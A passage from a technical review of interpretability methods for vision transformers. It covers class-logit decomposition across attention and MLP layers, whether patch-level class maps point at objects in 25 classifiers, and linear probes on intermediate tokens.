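Vilas and colleagues selected these examples by hand and don't report how common such groups are. But the 14 examples they list, seven from each model, all have neuron numbers of 40 or lower, so at least a sixth of the first 41 or so neurons in ViT-B/32 must have such groups. Groups that include an unrelated class, like the catamaran among the rodents, may also be typical. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a single neuron in CLIP often represents several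 unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

An attention layer fits the same description less neatly. Its value vectors are the 768 rows of its output matrix, and a coefficient adds up the matches between a key and all the tokens, weighted by attention. Vilas and colleagues then compared the two kinds of layer:

| Measure | Definition | Attention layers | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-value agreement | for each class, the highest cosine similarity between its weights and any value vector in the layer | above an untrained model in deeper blocks | the same, with higher peaks |
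| Key-value agreement | share of tokens for which one of the five most active value vectors has the correct class in its top five | higher than MLP layers in early blocks, with a peak in the last blocks | peak in the second-to-last blocks, generally lower than the attention peak |
| Compositionality | share of cases in which the layer's top class differs from those of its five most active value vectors | over 70% in the last blocks of most models | 30 to 50% in the second-to-last blocks |

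Class-value agreement depends only on the weights, not on any image. A high score means that the layer can promote a class, but not that it does so for the right inputs.

Key-value agreement adds this information. Five value vectors with five classes each cover at most 25 of the 1,000 classes, so random choices would score 2.5% or less. The agreement rate in the second-to-last MLP layers was significantly higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones in every model except the average-pooling one. In most models, the difference was smaller in the deeper attention layers. This doesn't prove that the neurons caused the correct answers, because a clear photograph could activate the right neurons and also be easy to classify for other reasons.

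The compositionality result means that a few neurons often determine what an MLP layer adds. In the second-to-last MLP layers, the layer's top class was also the top class of one of its five most active neurons in 50 to 70% of cases, although more than 3,000 neurons contribute to the layer's output.

Two of these comparisons are biased against attention. Within an attention head, one can rotate the 64 coordinates between the value matrix and the output matrix without changing the head's output at all. But this replaces all 64 of the head's value vectors with different ones. Training therefore has little reason to line up any single value vector with a class, even if the head as a whole adds very specific class evidence. An MLP layer doesn't have this freedom, because GELU acts on each coefficient separately. Lower class-value agreement and higher compositionality are what one would expect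 from attention on these grounds alone. (MLP layers also have four times as many value vectors to choose from, but this matters little. For random vectors, the best match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 instead of 0.11.)

Vilas and colleagues conclude that attention layers make weaker class updates, which start earlier and reach more tokens, while MLP layers make strong ones concentrated in the second-to-last blocks. The claim about MLP layers is well supported, since the change rate, the matching top classes and key-value agreement all peak at about the same depth. Key-value agreement also supports the claim that attention reaches more tokens, despite the disadvantage of arbitrary value vectors. The claim that attention's updates are weaker is less well supported, because it depends mostly on class-value agreement. Comparing the actual updates on real images would be a fairer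 test, for example by measuring how far $a_i^b$ and $m_i^b$ each raise the correct class above the average class.

### Why the MLP peak comes before the last block

In a model that classifies from the CLS token, the MLP layer in block 11 is the last one whose patch updates can affect the prediction. In the average-pooling model, the patch updates of block 12 also affect the prediction, and the match between the top classes of the MLP layer and the stream is highest in that block. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the final MLP layer can influence the output only in this model. This is true of its patch updates, but in the other models the final MLP layer also updates the CLS token, and this update, $m^{12}$, is one of the 26 terms of the logit.

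The peak one block before the last suggests that the class evidence from MLP layers matters mostly in the patch tokens, from which attention then carries it to the CLS token. If MLP layers helped mainly by adding class evidence directly to the CLS token, the last one could do so as well as any other. This is only a plausible hypothesis, because there is just one average-pooling model for comparison. That model also made little use of class-specific value vectors at any depth, possibly because it spreads each class over many of them.

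### Direct and indirect contributions

The logit decomposition covers only direct contributions, which are the updates that each layer adds to the CLS token. It does not count a layer's changes to patch tokens that a later attention layer uses.

For example, suppose the MLP layer in block 11 detects stripes in 20 patches and adds evidence for "zebra" to each, but adds nothing to the CLS token. In block 12, the CLS token attends to these patches and gains 4 points for "zebra". The decomposition assigns all 4 points to the attention layer in block 12 and none to the MLP layer in block 11, although the MLP layer supplied the evidence. So attention can dominate the CLS token's direct terms even in a model whose MLP layers make the strongest class updates to patches.

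One can follow this route a step further back. The patch tokens that attention uses are themselves sums of updates, so the attention term contains a part that came from a particular MLP layer. For the MLP layer in block 11, this part is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\, v_c \cdot \sum_{h} \sum_{i} \alpha_i^{12,h}\, W^{12,h}\, \tilde{m}_i^{11}$$

where $\tilde{m}_i^{11}$ is the MLP update of token $i$ after the scaling in the attention layer's own normalisation. The attention weights stay as they were in the forward pass. The formula therefore leaves out another effect the MLP layer may have, which is to change how much attention a patch receives.

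Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) called this a second-order effect and measured it in a CLIP ViT-B/32 by summing the contributions through all later attention layers. They replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer with their averages over about 5,000 images, which removes the image-specific part of those effects. ImageNet accuracy fell most when they did this in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects (9 to 11). This is consistent with MLP layers preparing the patches and attention then collecting the result. Layers 8 to 10 are also close to where Vilas and colleagues found the MLP peak, although the two studies used different models and measures.

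An alternative is to change a neuron's output and run the rest of the network again, which captures every route at once. When Gandelsman and colleagues did this for all the neurons in layer 9, accuracy fell to 52.3%. Replacing only their second-order effects lowered it to 29.6%, even though this removes less. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for what is missing. Later layers can adjust to the changed tokens when the network runs again, but the second-order calculation keeps their behaviour as it was. The 52.3% therefore shows how well the model performs without the layer's neurons, and the 29.6% shows how much of the original output passed through them by the second-order route.

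*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) estimates total effects for an ImageNet ViT-B/16. It treats each of 82,944 weight-matrix rows as a component, sets groups of rows to zero, and fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which rows were zeroed. The estimates include each row's indirect effects through later layers. But they depend on how the network behaves with many rows zeroed, whereas direct terms describe the original forward pass exactly.

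In *Lab Note*, swapping CLS tokens between images hardly affected accuracy until the last layers, so most of the class evidence must still have been in the patch tokens until then.

### Which layers contribute directly

In CLIP, the direct contributions come almost entirely from late attention layers. Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) replaced the direct terms of all MLP layers with their averages over the ImageNet validation set. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, and by less than two points in two larger models. They could also replace the terms of all but the last four attention layers without much loss. Averages are a better replacement than zero here because a large term doesn't help tell images apart if it is nearly the same for every image. According to their later paper, the direct terms of CLIP's MLP layers are nearly constant across images.

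The direct evidence is spread over more layers in ImageNet classifiers than in CLIP. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, wrote software that finds the terms automatically, even in architectures that merge patches or restrict attention to windows. They replaced the direct contributions of one layer after another with averages, starting from the last layer. In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy dropped to zero after only a few layers were replaced. In the models trained on ImageNet, including DeiT, it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers. DINO, which trains on ImageNet images without labels, showed the same gradual decline, so the training data may matter more here than the labels. The first few layers contributed little directly in any of the models.

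Chang and colleagues tested the opposite case, keeping only some of the terms. They used a small ViT trained on ImageNet that classifies from the average token, and passed the class head only the updates from certain blocks, with attention and MLP updates combined:

| Updates that reach the class head | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Block 12 only | 78.70% |
| Block 11 only | 79.70% |
| Blocks 11 and 12 | 80.14% |
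| Blocks 10 to 12 | 80.22% |
| Blocks 2 to 12 | 80.36% |
| All blocks and the initial tokens | 80.31% |

Either of the last two blocks is almost enough by itself, which agrees with the gradual decline that Balasubramanian and colleagues found. It also means that accuracy can't be divided among layers the way a logit can. Removing block 11 or block 12 alone would hardly change accuracy, but that wouldn't show that both are unimportant. The slight gain from leaving out the earliest terms amounts to 25 of the 50,000 validation images, too few to mean much.

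The early blocks are still necessary because the later ones build on their output. Chang and colleagues also trained a DeiT-S in which only the updates of blocks 7 to 12 reached the class head, while the early blocks fed the later ones as usual. Its accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary model, so the first six blocks can contribute to the prediction entirely through the later ones.

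In all three studies, direct class evidence comes from the late layers. The studies don't establish whether attention contributes most of this evidence in ImageNet classifiers, as it does in CLIP, because Chang and colleagues combine attention and MLP updates, and Balasubramanian and colleagues remove both as they work backwards through the network. An easy test would be to repeat the CLIP experiment on a standard ViT-B/16, replacing only the CLS token's 12 MLP terms with their averages.

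### Contributions of single heads

The same sum can show what individual heads contribute. Balasubramanian and colleagues split the last five blocks of DeiT-B/16 into 60 attention heads and five MLP layers, and looked for the class weight vectors along which each component's output varied most. For one randomly chosen component, the classes were wardrobe, medicine cabinet, window shade, desk, barbershop, refrigerator, library, shoji screen, bathtub and dining table. The component seems to respond to indoor scenes in general, but ImageNet has no class for that, so the method lists specific things found indoors.

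Few components have such a clear, unique role. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that many components encode the same feature, particularly in models trained on ImageNet, and that one component can encode several features. They therefore scored every component on every feature instead of giving each one a single label.

These scores were good enough to change the model's behaviour in a useful way. The Waterbirds dataset consists of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and models often mistake the background for evidence about the bird. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose the ten components of DeiT most associated with location but not with birds, and replaced their direct contributions with averages:

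| Bird and background | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird on land | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| Land bird on water | 78.7% | 88.6% |
| Water bird on water | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| Land bird on land | 99.1% | 98.0% |

Accuracy rose where the background was misleading and fell slightly where it was helpful, as expected if these components carried evidence from the background. Gandelsman and colleagues had done the same with CLIP in 2023, raising its accuracy on the worst of the four groups from 48% to 73%. Therefore, at least some of the evidence from an object and from its background reaches the output through different components, even though the final logit combines all the evidence into one number.

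Showing single contributions as pictures is less reliable than showing them as class scores. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with an image generator that normally receives the output of a large CLIP model. Given the updates of single heads or MLP layers, the generator often produced similar pictures that didn't resemble the input image and didn't consistently match the pictures from the residual stream. A class head avoids part of this problem because it is linear once $\sigma$ is fixed. The scores of the separate updates must therefore add up to the score of the whole, which isn't guaranteed for pictures from a nonlinear generator.

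## Checking whether a patch map points at the object

A more direct picture draws the score (logit) of one class, such as "elephant", at every patch token as a map over the image. People who use such maps usually assume that the highest values lie on the elephant. This is reasonable for ViT-B/32, since Vilas and colleagues found that its object patches rank the correct class first more often than its background patches do. But in some accurate classifiers, "elephant" tends to score lower on the elephant than on its surroundings. To find out how common this is, Schaffer and colleagues reduced each model's maps to a single number and compared 25 classifiers.

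### From a map to a single number

For an image with true class $y$, let $s_i$ be the logit of $y$ at patch $i$. A patch counts as part of the object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the object's outline, and as background otherwise. With $O$ as the set of object patches and $B$ as the set of background patches, the mean object score and the mean background score are

$$S_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{i \in O} s_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{bg}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} s_i$$

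The map is aligned if $S_{\text{obj}}$ is higher than $S_{\text{bg}}$, and inverted if it is lower. Suppose an elephant covers two patches with logits of 9 and 5, and the background covers three with logits of 6, 4 and 2. The means are 7 and 4, so the map is aligned, even though one background patch has a higher logit than one of the elephant patches.

Over a large set of images, $A$ is the fraction with an aligned map:

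$$A = \frac{\text{number of images with } S_{\text{obj}} > S_{\text{bg}}}{\text{number of images}}$$

Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if $A$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable if it is in between. These thresholds are a convention that divides the scale into three equal parts. If a model's maps were unrelated to the object's location, $A$ would be around 50%.

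### The survey

The survey needed images with outlined objects. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, describe a collection of 100 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, in which annotators outlined the parts of each object by hand. The parts together cover the whole object, so joining them gives its outline. These are 13 of the 25 results, with each model's accuracy on the same images:

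| Classifier | $A$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet only | 98.7% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on a larger dataset | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-S/16 | 98.4% | 88.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.8% | 93.2% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-g/14 | 75.6% | 93.1% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 70.5% | 82.2% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/32, sharpness-aware training | 14.4% | 89.1% |
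| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | 4.1% | 78.9% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |

Of the 25 classifiers, 19 are aligned, most of them very strongly. Two versions of DINOv2-L are in the middle category, and the last four models in the table are inverted. Image encoders trained like CLIP behave the opposite way from most classifiers. All 26 that Schaffer and colleagues list for comparison have an $A$ between 1.5% and 22.5%.

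You can't tell from a model's accuracy whether its maps point at the object. DeiT-S is more accurate than ViT-S/16, a model of the same size, but its maps point away from the object in almost every image.

The accuracies are high partly because PartImageNet++ takes all its images from ImageNet's training set. A ViT-B/16 with sharpness-aware training gets 92.4% right here, while *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (Chen, Hsieh and Gong, 2021) reports 79.9% on the validation set. The values of $A$ also describe maps of images that the models, or at least their class heads, were probably trained on, and maps of new images could be different. An easy check would be to repeat the survey with the ImageNet-S outlines that Vilas and colleagues used, which belong to validation images.

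### Differences between training methods

Sharpness-aware minimisation changes how a network updates its weights. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss at the current weights and takes a step to reduce it. The sharpness-aware method first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. Chen and colleagues found that the method raised the validation accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 74.6% to 79.9%.

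Both sharpness-aware models in the survey are inverted, but either sharpness-aware minimisation or weaker data augmentation could be responsible. Chen and colleagues trained their models with only basic image preprocessing, whereas the aligned ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone used stronger augmentation. The 74.6% model would be a better comparison because it used the same basic preprocessing without sharpness-aware minimisation, but the survey does not include it.

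Chen and colleagues also found that the CLS token's attention maps in a ViT-S/16 looked clearer after sharpness-aware training. This is compatible with the larger models' inverted patch maps, because an attention map shows how much weight the CLS token gives each patch, while a patch map shows how the class head would score that patch by itself. A patch can supply most of the evidence for a class and still score low for it.

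Model size has no consistent effect either. The two smaller DeiT models are inverted and the largest is aligned, but ViT-S/16 is as strongly aligned as ViT-B/16. In the DINOv2 family, $A$ is lowest for the second-largest model.

### Depth and groups of classes

The object patches of ViT-B/16 gain their advantage only in the later blocks, so an $A$ near 50% in block 3 doesn't mean that the model's later maps are wrong. Comparing one model's early blocks with another model's late ones would be misleading.

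In DINOv2-L, the maps also depend on what the image shows. Schaffer and colleagues separated the animal classes from all the others:

| Classes | Second-to-last block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | inverted | leaning towards unexplainable |
| Everything else | unexplainable | aligned |

Both groups move towards alignment in the last block, but they start from different levels. The model's overall $A$ of 63.5% therefore describes neither group well. About 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are animals. If $A$ were 40% for animals and 79% for everything else, for example, the average would be about 63%. Maps would then usually be right for a teapot but more often wrong than right for a tiger, while a reader who saw only the overall figure would think the model's maps were slightly better than chance.

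The label "unexplainable" can thus refer to a model that scores the object and background almost the same in every image, or to one where the differences are large but go in opposite directions for different classes. A separate $A$ for each group of classes would help in the second case but not in the first.

### Token length

The true class's average logit is negative in all four inverted models, so the length of the tokens could in principle cause the inversion. If a token points away from the class weights, making it longer lowers its logit further. Object patches could then score lower than background patches just because their tokens are longer. Schaffer and colleagues measured both the scores and the lengths (after the final normalisation):

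| Model | Mean logit, object | Mean logit, background | Mean length, object | Mean length, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware | −10.07 | −8.33 | 10.99 | 10.77 |
| ViT-B/32, sharpness-aware | −10.09 | −8.87 | 13.22 | 13.16 |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | −2.99 | −0.13 | 25.88 | 24.44 |
| DeiT-S/16 | −4.73 | −0.57 | 23.06 | 21.54 |

Object tokens are slightly longer (7% in DeiT-S), but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Making an average background token 7% longer would lower its logit from −0.57 to about −0.61, still far above −4.73. $A$ also stays nearly the same when computed with cosine similarity, which ignores length. The inversion therefore comes from the direction of the tokens.

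The map of the true class can also look inverted because the logits of all classes are lower on the object than on the background, and neither check rules this out. This can happen even when the true class's logit, relative to those of the other classes, is higher on the object.

Suppose the average logit over all classes in DeiT-S were −9 on the object and −1 on the background. The true class's logit would then be 4.3 points above that average on the object but only 0.4 above it on the background. The published averages cover only the true class, so they don't show whether something like this happens. Subtracting each patch's mean logit over all classes before computing $A$ would show whether it does.

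### Register tokens

Unusual background patches may also make a patch map point away from the object. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2.4% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have far larger norms than the rest, mostly in uniform parts of the background. These tokens contain less information about their own position and pixels than normal patch tokens, but more about the whole image. A linear classifier trained on one such token per image identified the aircraft type in 79.1% of images, compared with 17.1% for a normal patch token.

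This is the origin of the theory that ViTs without registers use some patches to store information about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, the patch tokens with unusually large norms disappeared.

If these background patches also score high for the true class, they raise $S_{\text{bg}}$ and could cause inverted maps. One would then expect models with registers to be aligned and models without them to be inverted. Schaffer and colleagues compared DINOv2 models of four sizes:

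| Model | $A$ without registers | $A$ with registers |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| DINOv2-B | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| DINOv2-L | 63.5% | 41.1% |
| DINOv2-g | 75.6% | 96.8% |

The two smaller models provide little evidence about this theory, because Darcet and colleagues found tokens with unusually large norms only in DINOv2 models of size L and above. In the two larger models, $A$ changes a lot, but in opposite directions.

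DINOv2-g is probably the clearest test. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that the patches that stand out in its attention map also have unusually long tokens, whereas in DINOv2-L they found a patch that dominated the attention map without an unusually long token. The 21-point rise in DINOv2-g fits the idea that storage patches raise the background score. But DINOv2-g was already aligned without registers, as were most of the other classifiers that lack them. Registers may therefore affect how often maps are aligned, but their absence doesn't explain why some models are inverted.

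A rough calculation suggests why the effect is limited. DINOv2-g divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 patches, of which about 6 would be storage patches. If the object covers 30% of the image, about 179 patches are background. Even if the 6 storage patches each scored 10 points higher than the other background patches, they would raise the mean background score by only 6 × 10 / 179 ≈ 0.3 points. This could reverse the map only in images where the object and background scores are already close.

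### Training on artificial images

The survey compares finished models that differ in many ways at once. To change one thing at a time, Schaffer and colleagues trained small classifiers on artificial images. Each image is 20 × 20 pixels of random noise with an 8 × 8 pixel "object" inserted at a random place. The object's 192 colour values vary randomly around averages that depend on its class, and they don't form a recognisable shape. The network has to find the object and work out which class it fits best. Each network cuts the image into 100 patches and has 12 blocks, like ViT-B, but a width of only 24.

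The background noise is independent of the class, so unlike the snow around a dogsled, it contains no clues to the class. Any class evidence in a background patch must have come from the object through attention.

The most important setting is the object-to-background noise ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average variance of the object's values}}{\text{average variance of the background's values}}}$$

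At a ratio of 4, the object's values vary four times as widely as the background's. Schaffer and colleagues combined 11 noise levels with 10 or 20 classes and three amounts of variation within a class. They trained each of these 66 combinations with three random seeds, which makes 198 networks in total. The direction of the maps depended strongly on the ratio:

| Object-to-background ratio | Typical result |
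|---|---|
| Well below 1 (strong background noise) | aligned |
| Near 1 | unexplainable |
| Well above 1 (weak background noise) | inverted |

The pattern was clearer with 10 classes than with 20. It also appeared in a second set of experiments, in which the classes differed in how their values varied as well as in their averages.

The inverted networks had still learned the task. At ratios far from 1, where the maps had the clearest direction, almost all the classifiers reached nearly 100% accuracy. The task is harder near a ratio of 1, because the object differs less from the noise around it, but networks trained on the same task still had similar accuracy.

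The ratio makes one direction more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the result also depends on the random seed, which changes a network's starting weights and the random examples it receives, but not the task. In one setting with strong background noise, where aligned maps are typical, one of the three seeds produced a classifier with partly inverted maps. In another setting, some seeds produced aligned maps for some classes and inverted maps for others, much like the split between animals and other classes in DINOv2-L. Seeds differed most in a parallel experiment where networks learned to match images with paired vectors instead of classes. Three seeds of the same setting produced one aligned, one unexplainable and one inverted network.

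These results are a reason to interpret the survey cautiously. With 100,000 images, random variation between images changes $A$ by only a fraction of a percentage point, so the measured values are precise for each set of weights. But the survey usually has only one set of weights for each combination of architecture and training method, and a second DeiT-S trained in the same way might have quite different maps. Showing that sharpness-aware minimisation or a small model size causes inversion would require training several models of each kind.

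The experiments don't show why the noise ratio has this effect, and photographs don't have a single ratio to look up in the table. The data also can't fully explain the results for real models, since the survey contains both aligned and inverted classifiers trained only on ImageNet.

### Identical predictions with opposite maps

If the same task can produce maps in either direction, the inverted networks need not be worse, even in ways that accuracy doesn't show. Schaffer and colleagues proved this by constructing a very small transformer that can make exactly the same optimal predictions with aligned, inverted or nearly uniform maps.

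In this model, an image is a row of numbers. One number is the object, at a random position, and the others are random background. For a given class, each number provides evidence $e$, which is proportional to the number's probability density if it is an object of that class, divided by its density if it is background. Since the object could be anywhere, the best possible classifier adds up the evidence from all positions. If $v$ is this sum, the class's logit is $\log v$ plus a constant that depends only on the class.

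A transformer with a single attention layer can do this in three steps:

1. Each patch token stores its evidence $e$ for a class in one coordinate. The CLS token starts with 0 there.
2. Attention gives all tokens equal weight, so every token receives the same update, $\alpha v$. The number $\alpha$ is part of the attention layer's weights.
3. The class head divides the coordinate by $\alpha$ and takes the logarithm.

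After attention, the CLS token contains $\alpha v$. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives $v$, so its logit is correct whatever the value of $\alpha$. A patch token also keeps its own evidence in the residual stream, so it contains $e + \alpha v$. Applying the class head to it gives the score

$$s = \log\!\left(\frac{e + \alpha v}{\alpha}\right) = \log\!\left(v + \frac{e}{\alpha}\right)$$

plus the same constant. The patch score therefore depends on $\alpha$, although the model's prediction does not.

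Take an image with three patches, where the object provides evidence of 8 and the two background patches provide 1 each. The sum $v$ is 10. The table shows the numbers just before the logarithm, which doesn't change their order:

| $\alpha$ | CLS token | Object patch | Each background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 1 = 10 | (8 + 10) / 1 = 18 | (1 + 10) / 1 = 11 | aligned |
| −2 | −20 / −2 = 10 | (8 − 20) / −2 = 6 | (1 − 20) / −2 = 9.5 | inverted |
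| 100 | 1,000 / 100 = 10 | (8 + 1,000) / 100 = 10.08 | (1 + 1,000) / 100 = 10.01 | nearly uniform |

With $\alpha = -2$, the attention layer reverses the sign of the evidence it collects into the CLS token, and the class head reverses it back. A patch's own evidence doesn't go through the attention layer, so only the class head reverses it, and patches with stronger evidence get lower scores. The object therefore has the lowest value on the map, even though it is the main reason for the correct prediction.

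With $\alpha = 100$, the shared update is so large that each patch's own evidence hardly matters. This resembles the earlier example of a cat on a lawn, where a large shared part of the logits made every patch rank "cat" first.

According to the theorem, the expected difference between $S_{\text{obj}}$ and $S_{\text{bg}}$ is positive for every $\alpha$ above 0 and negative for every $\alpha$ of −1 or below, as long as the class differs from the background. As $\alpha$ grows in either direction, the difference approaches zero in every image. The signs hold on average but not in every image, because a background number can happen to look more like the object than the object itself does.

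Values of $\alpha$ between −1 and 0 are excluded because they can require the logarithm of a negative number. In the example, $\alpha = -0.5$ would give the object patch (8 − 5) / −0.5 = −6. Real class heads are linear, so they don't take a logarithm. Schaffer and colleagues show that without the logarithm, the toy model still predicts the same classes and its maps are inverted for every negative $\alpha$, but its probabilities are no longer exact.

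Because the logits are identical, a training loss that depends only on them can't favour one map over another. Ordinary weight decay doesn't favour a direction either, since $\alpha = 2$ and $\alpha = -2$ lead to weights of the same size. In this model, the direction has to come from something else, such as the starting weights or the path training takes.

The theorem shows that a model can classify well without having aligned maps, but it doesn't predict the maps of any real classifier. The toy model has one attention layer, no MLP layers and equal attention to all tokens. It also needs a separate coordinate for each class plus one more, which would be 1,001 for ImageNet, while ViT-B has a width of only 768. The proof doesn't show how often training would lead to a negative $\alpha$, or whether the inverted DeiT models use a similar reversal of signs.

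### What $A$ does not measure

The toy model also shows a weakness of $A$. With $\alpha = 100$, the object's score is barely higher than the background's, yet the map still counts as aligned under $A$, just as it does with $\alpha = 1$. In the theorem, such maps are unexplainable because the difference approaches zero, whereas in the survey a model is unexplainable if its $A$ is in the middle third. A model with almost uniform maps could therefore have an $A$ of 98% and count as aligned in the survey.

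The size of the gap varies between real models. On average, object patches score 4.2 points lower than background patches in DeiT-S, but only 1.2 points lower in the sharpness-aware ViT-B/32. These figures are hard to compare directly because logits have different scales in different models. Dividing each image's gap by the standard deviation of its patch scores would help.

Averages can also hide how scores are spread across patches. Suppose an object covers ten patches, of which one scores 30 and the others 0, while every background patch scores 1. The mean object score is 3, so the map counts as aligned, but nine of the ten object patches score lower than every background patch. It helps to also report the probability that a randomly chosen object patch scores higher than a randomly chosen background patch, which is only 10% here.

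A high $A$ may have little to do with the class. Photographers tend to put the main object near the centre, so a model that gave higher scores to central patches in every image would often produce aligned maps. To check for this, one can recompute $A$ with the outlines swapped between images. If $A$ is 95% with the correct outlines and 85% with the swapped ones, most of the apparent success comes from the typical position of objects.

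### Testing a new model

Anyone who wants to use patch maps from a new classifier can test them first with a set of outlined images. The images should be ones the model hasn't trained on and should resemble those it will be used for. About 1,000 are enough to keep the standard error of $A$ below two percentage points. In pseudocode, with the block and normalisation chosen as described earlier:

```
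for each image with true class y and an object outline:
    logits = head(final_norm(patch_tokens))     # one row per patch
    score  = logits[:, y] - mean of each row
    gap    = mean(score on object) - mean(score on background)
    save gap, gap / standard_deviation(score)

A = share of images with gap > 0
repeat with outlines swapped between images
repeat with score = logits[:, y]                # as in the survey
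```

The last line gives a figure to compare with the published survey. If the two versions of $A$ differ a lot, the raw logits mostly reflect something other than the true class, and the adjusted scores are better for the maps.

The maps are suitable for locating objects if $A$ is high, clearly above the value for swapped outlines, and based on gaps that are large compared with the variation within each image. Given the results for DINOv2-L, these conditions should hold for each important group of classes, not just overall. If $A$ is near 50%, the individual gaps should be checked, because they may all be small or large ones may cancel out.

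If $A$ is very low, one could reverse the map's colours. For DeiT-S, this would make the map point at the object in nearly 99% of the survey's images. But the reversed map no longer shows how strongly the class head responds to each patch, and the test justifies the reversal only for the kinds of images and classes it included.

The result applies to one set of weights, so the test needs repeating after fine-tuning or after switching to another checkpoint of the same architecture. The timm library offers several versions of ViT-B/16, and $A$ is 98.4% for one and 6.4% for another.

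## Choosing between the class head, a trained probe and other readouts

When the class head scores poorly on an intermediate token, as in DeiT's early blocks, the token may lack class information or may contain it in a form that the class head doesn't decode correctly. Training a new classifier on the same tokens can often distinguish these cases.

### What a low score can mean

Suppose a model has three classes, and its class head has the weights (1, 0, 0) for "cat", (0, 1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0, 1) for "fox". An intermediate block produces these tokens:

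| Image | Token | Class head's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 1, 0) | dog |
| Dog | (0, 0, 1) | fox |
| Fox | (1, 0, 0) | cat |

The class head is always wrong, even though the token contains enough information to identify the animal. A new linear classifier with the same three weight vectors in a different order would identify it every time.

When a token contains class information that the class head's predictions don't reflect, the head probably gives that information too little weight or counts it towards the wrong classes. The information is less likely to lie in directions that don't affect the logits. There may be few such directions, because 1,000 class weight vectors can easily span all 768 dimensions of a ViT-B token.

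Counting the readout's predictions separately for each true class is a quick first check. If zebra images nearly always produce "teapot" and other images rarely do, the token distinguishes zebras from other things, even though the class head mislabels them.

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe replaces the class head with new weights for one block:

$$\text{logit}_c = p_c^{\,b} \cdot x^b + q_c^{\,b}$$

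The weights $p_c^{\,b}$ and constants $q_c^{\,b}$ come from training on labelled images while the network itself stays fixed. After testing the probe on new images, one can compare it with the class head:

| Class head | Probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The token encodes the class in the form that the class head uses |
| Low | High | The token encodes the class in another form |
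| Low | Low | The class is absent, needs a nonlinear classifier, or the probe had too little training data |
| High | Low | The probe had too little training data or a poor fit |

If the class head scores high and a probe scores low, the tokens still contain the class information. The class head is a linear classifier, so a probe on the normalised tokens could in principle learn the same weights and should do about as well with enough data.

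For ViT-B, each probe has 769,000 parameters to train. Vilas and colleagues trained a separate probe for every token position and layer of a ViT-B/32, using ten images per class. Their 600 probes have over 400 million parameters in total, several times as many as the model. The class head needs no training images and only a single forward pass over the test images.

The probes were more accurate than the class head in some inner layers, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches the model relied on. A probe can learn to use any information that helps predict the labels, even if the network does not use it.

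If every patch in a zebra photograph is labelled "zebra" in training, a probe on patch tokens learns to predict "zebra" for the grass as well, so its map doesn't show where the zebra is. Training a new head on the CLS token avoids this problem but may not change the maps much, as Schaffer and colleagues found with their CLS-only heads for DINOv2.

### Intermediate CLS tokens

*Lab Note* reports that the accuracy of probes on the CLS token rose gradually with depth in five models: a supervised ViT-B/16, a distilled DeiT, BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP. It compares the probes with the class head only for the ViT-B/16, so the probes' lead mentioned earlier comes from that model alone.

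At least in this model, the mismatch is only partial. Identifiability at layer 5 is about 95%, but it would be at or below chance if the mismatch were as complete as in the cat, dog and fox example. The class head seems to decode much of what the CLS token encodes at this depth, but not enough to rank the right class first.

Naseer and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch in DeiT, where the class head's accuracy was almost zero in the first six blocks. They inserted a small trainable module between each block and the class head and kept all the existing weights fixed. Each module works in three steps:

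1. A linear layer transforms the CLS token.
2. A convolutional block processes the patch tokens as a 14 × 14 grid and averages the result into a single vector.
3. The module adds the two vectors and passes the sum to the class head.

After one epoch of training on ImageNet, the readouts were much more accurate, especially in the earlier blocks. Training took less than a day on one GPU, even for the largest of the three models.

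Naseer and colleagues' experiment shows that early blocks contain a good deal of usable class information, but not that the CLS token contains it. They conclude that the modules solved the misalignment, although the second step also brings in information from the patch tokens, which the CLS token may not have received yet. Training the modules with only the linear layer would separate the effect of realignment from that of the added patch information.

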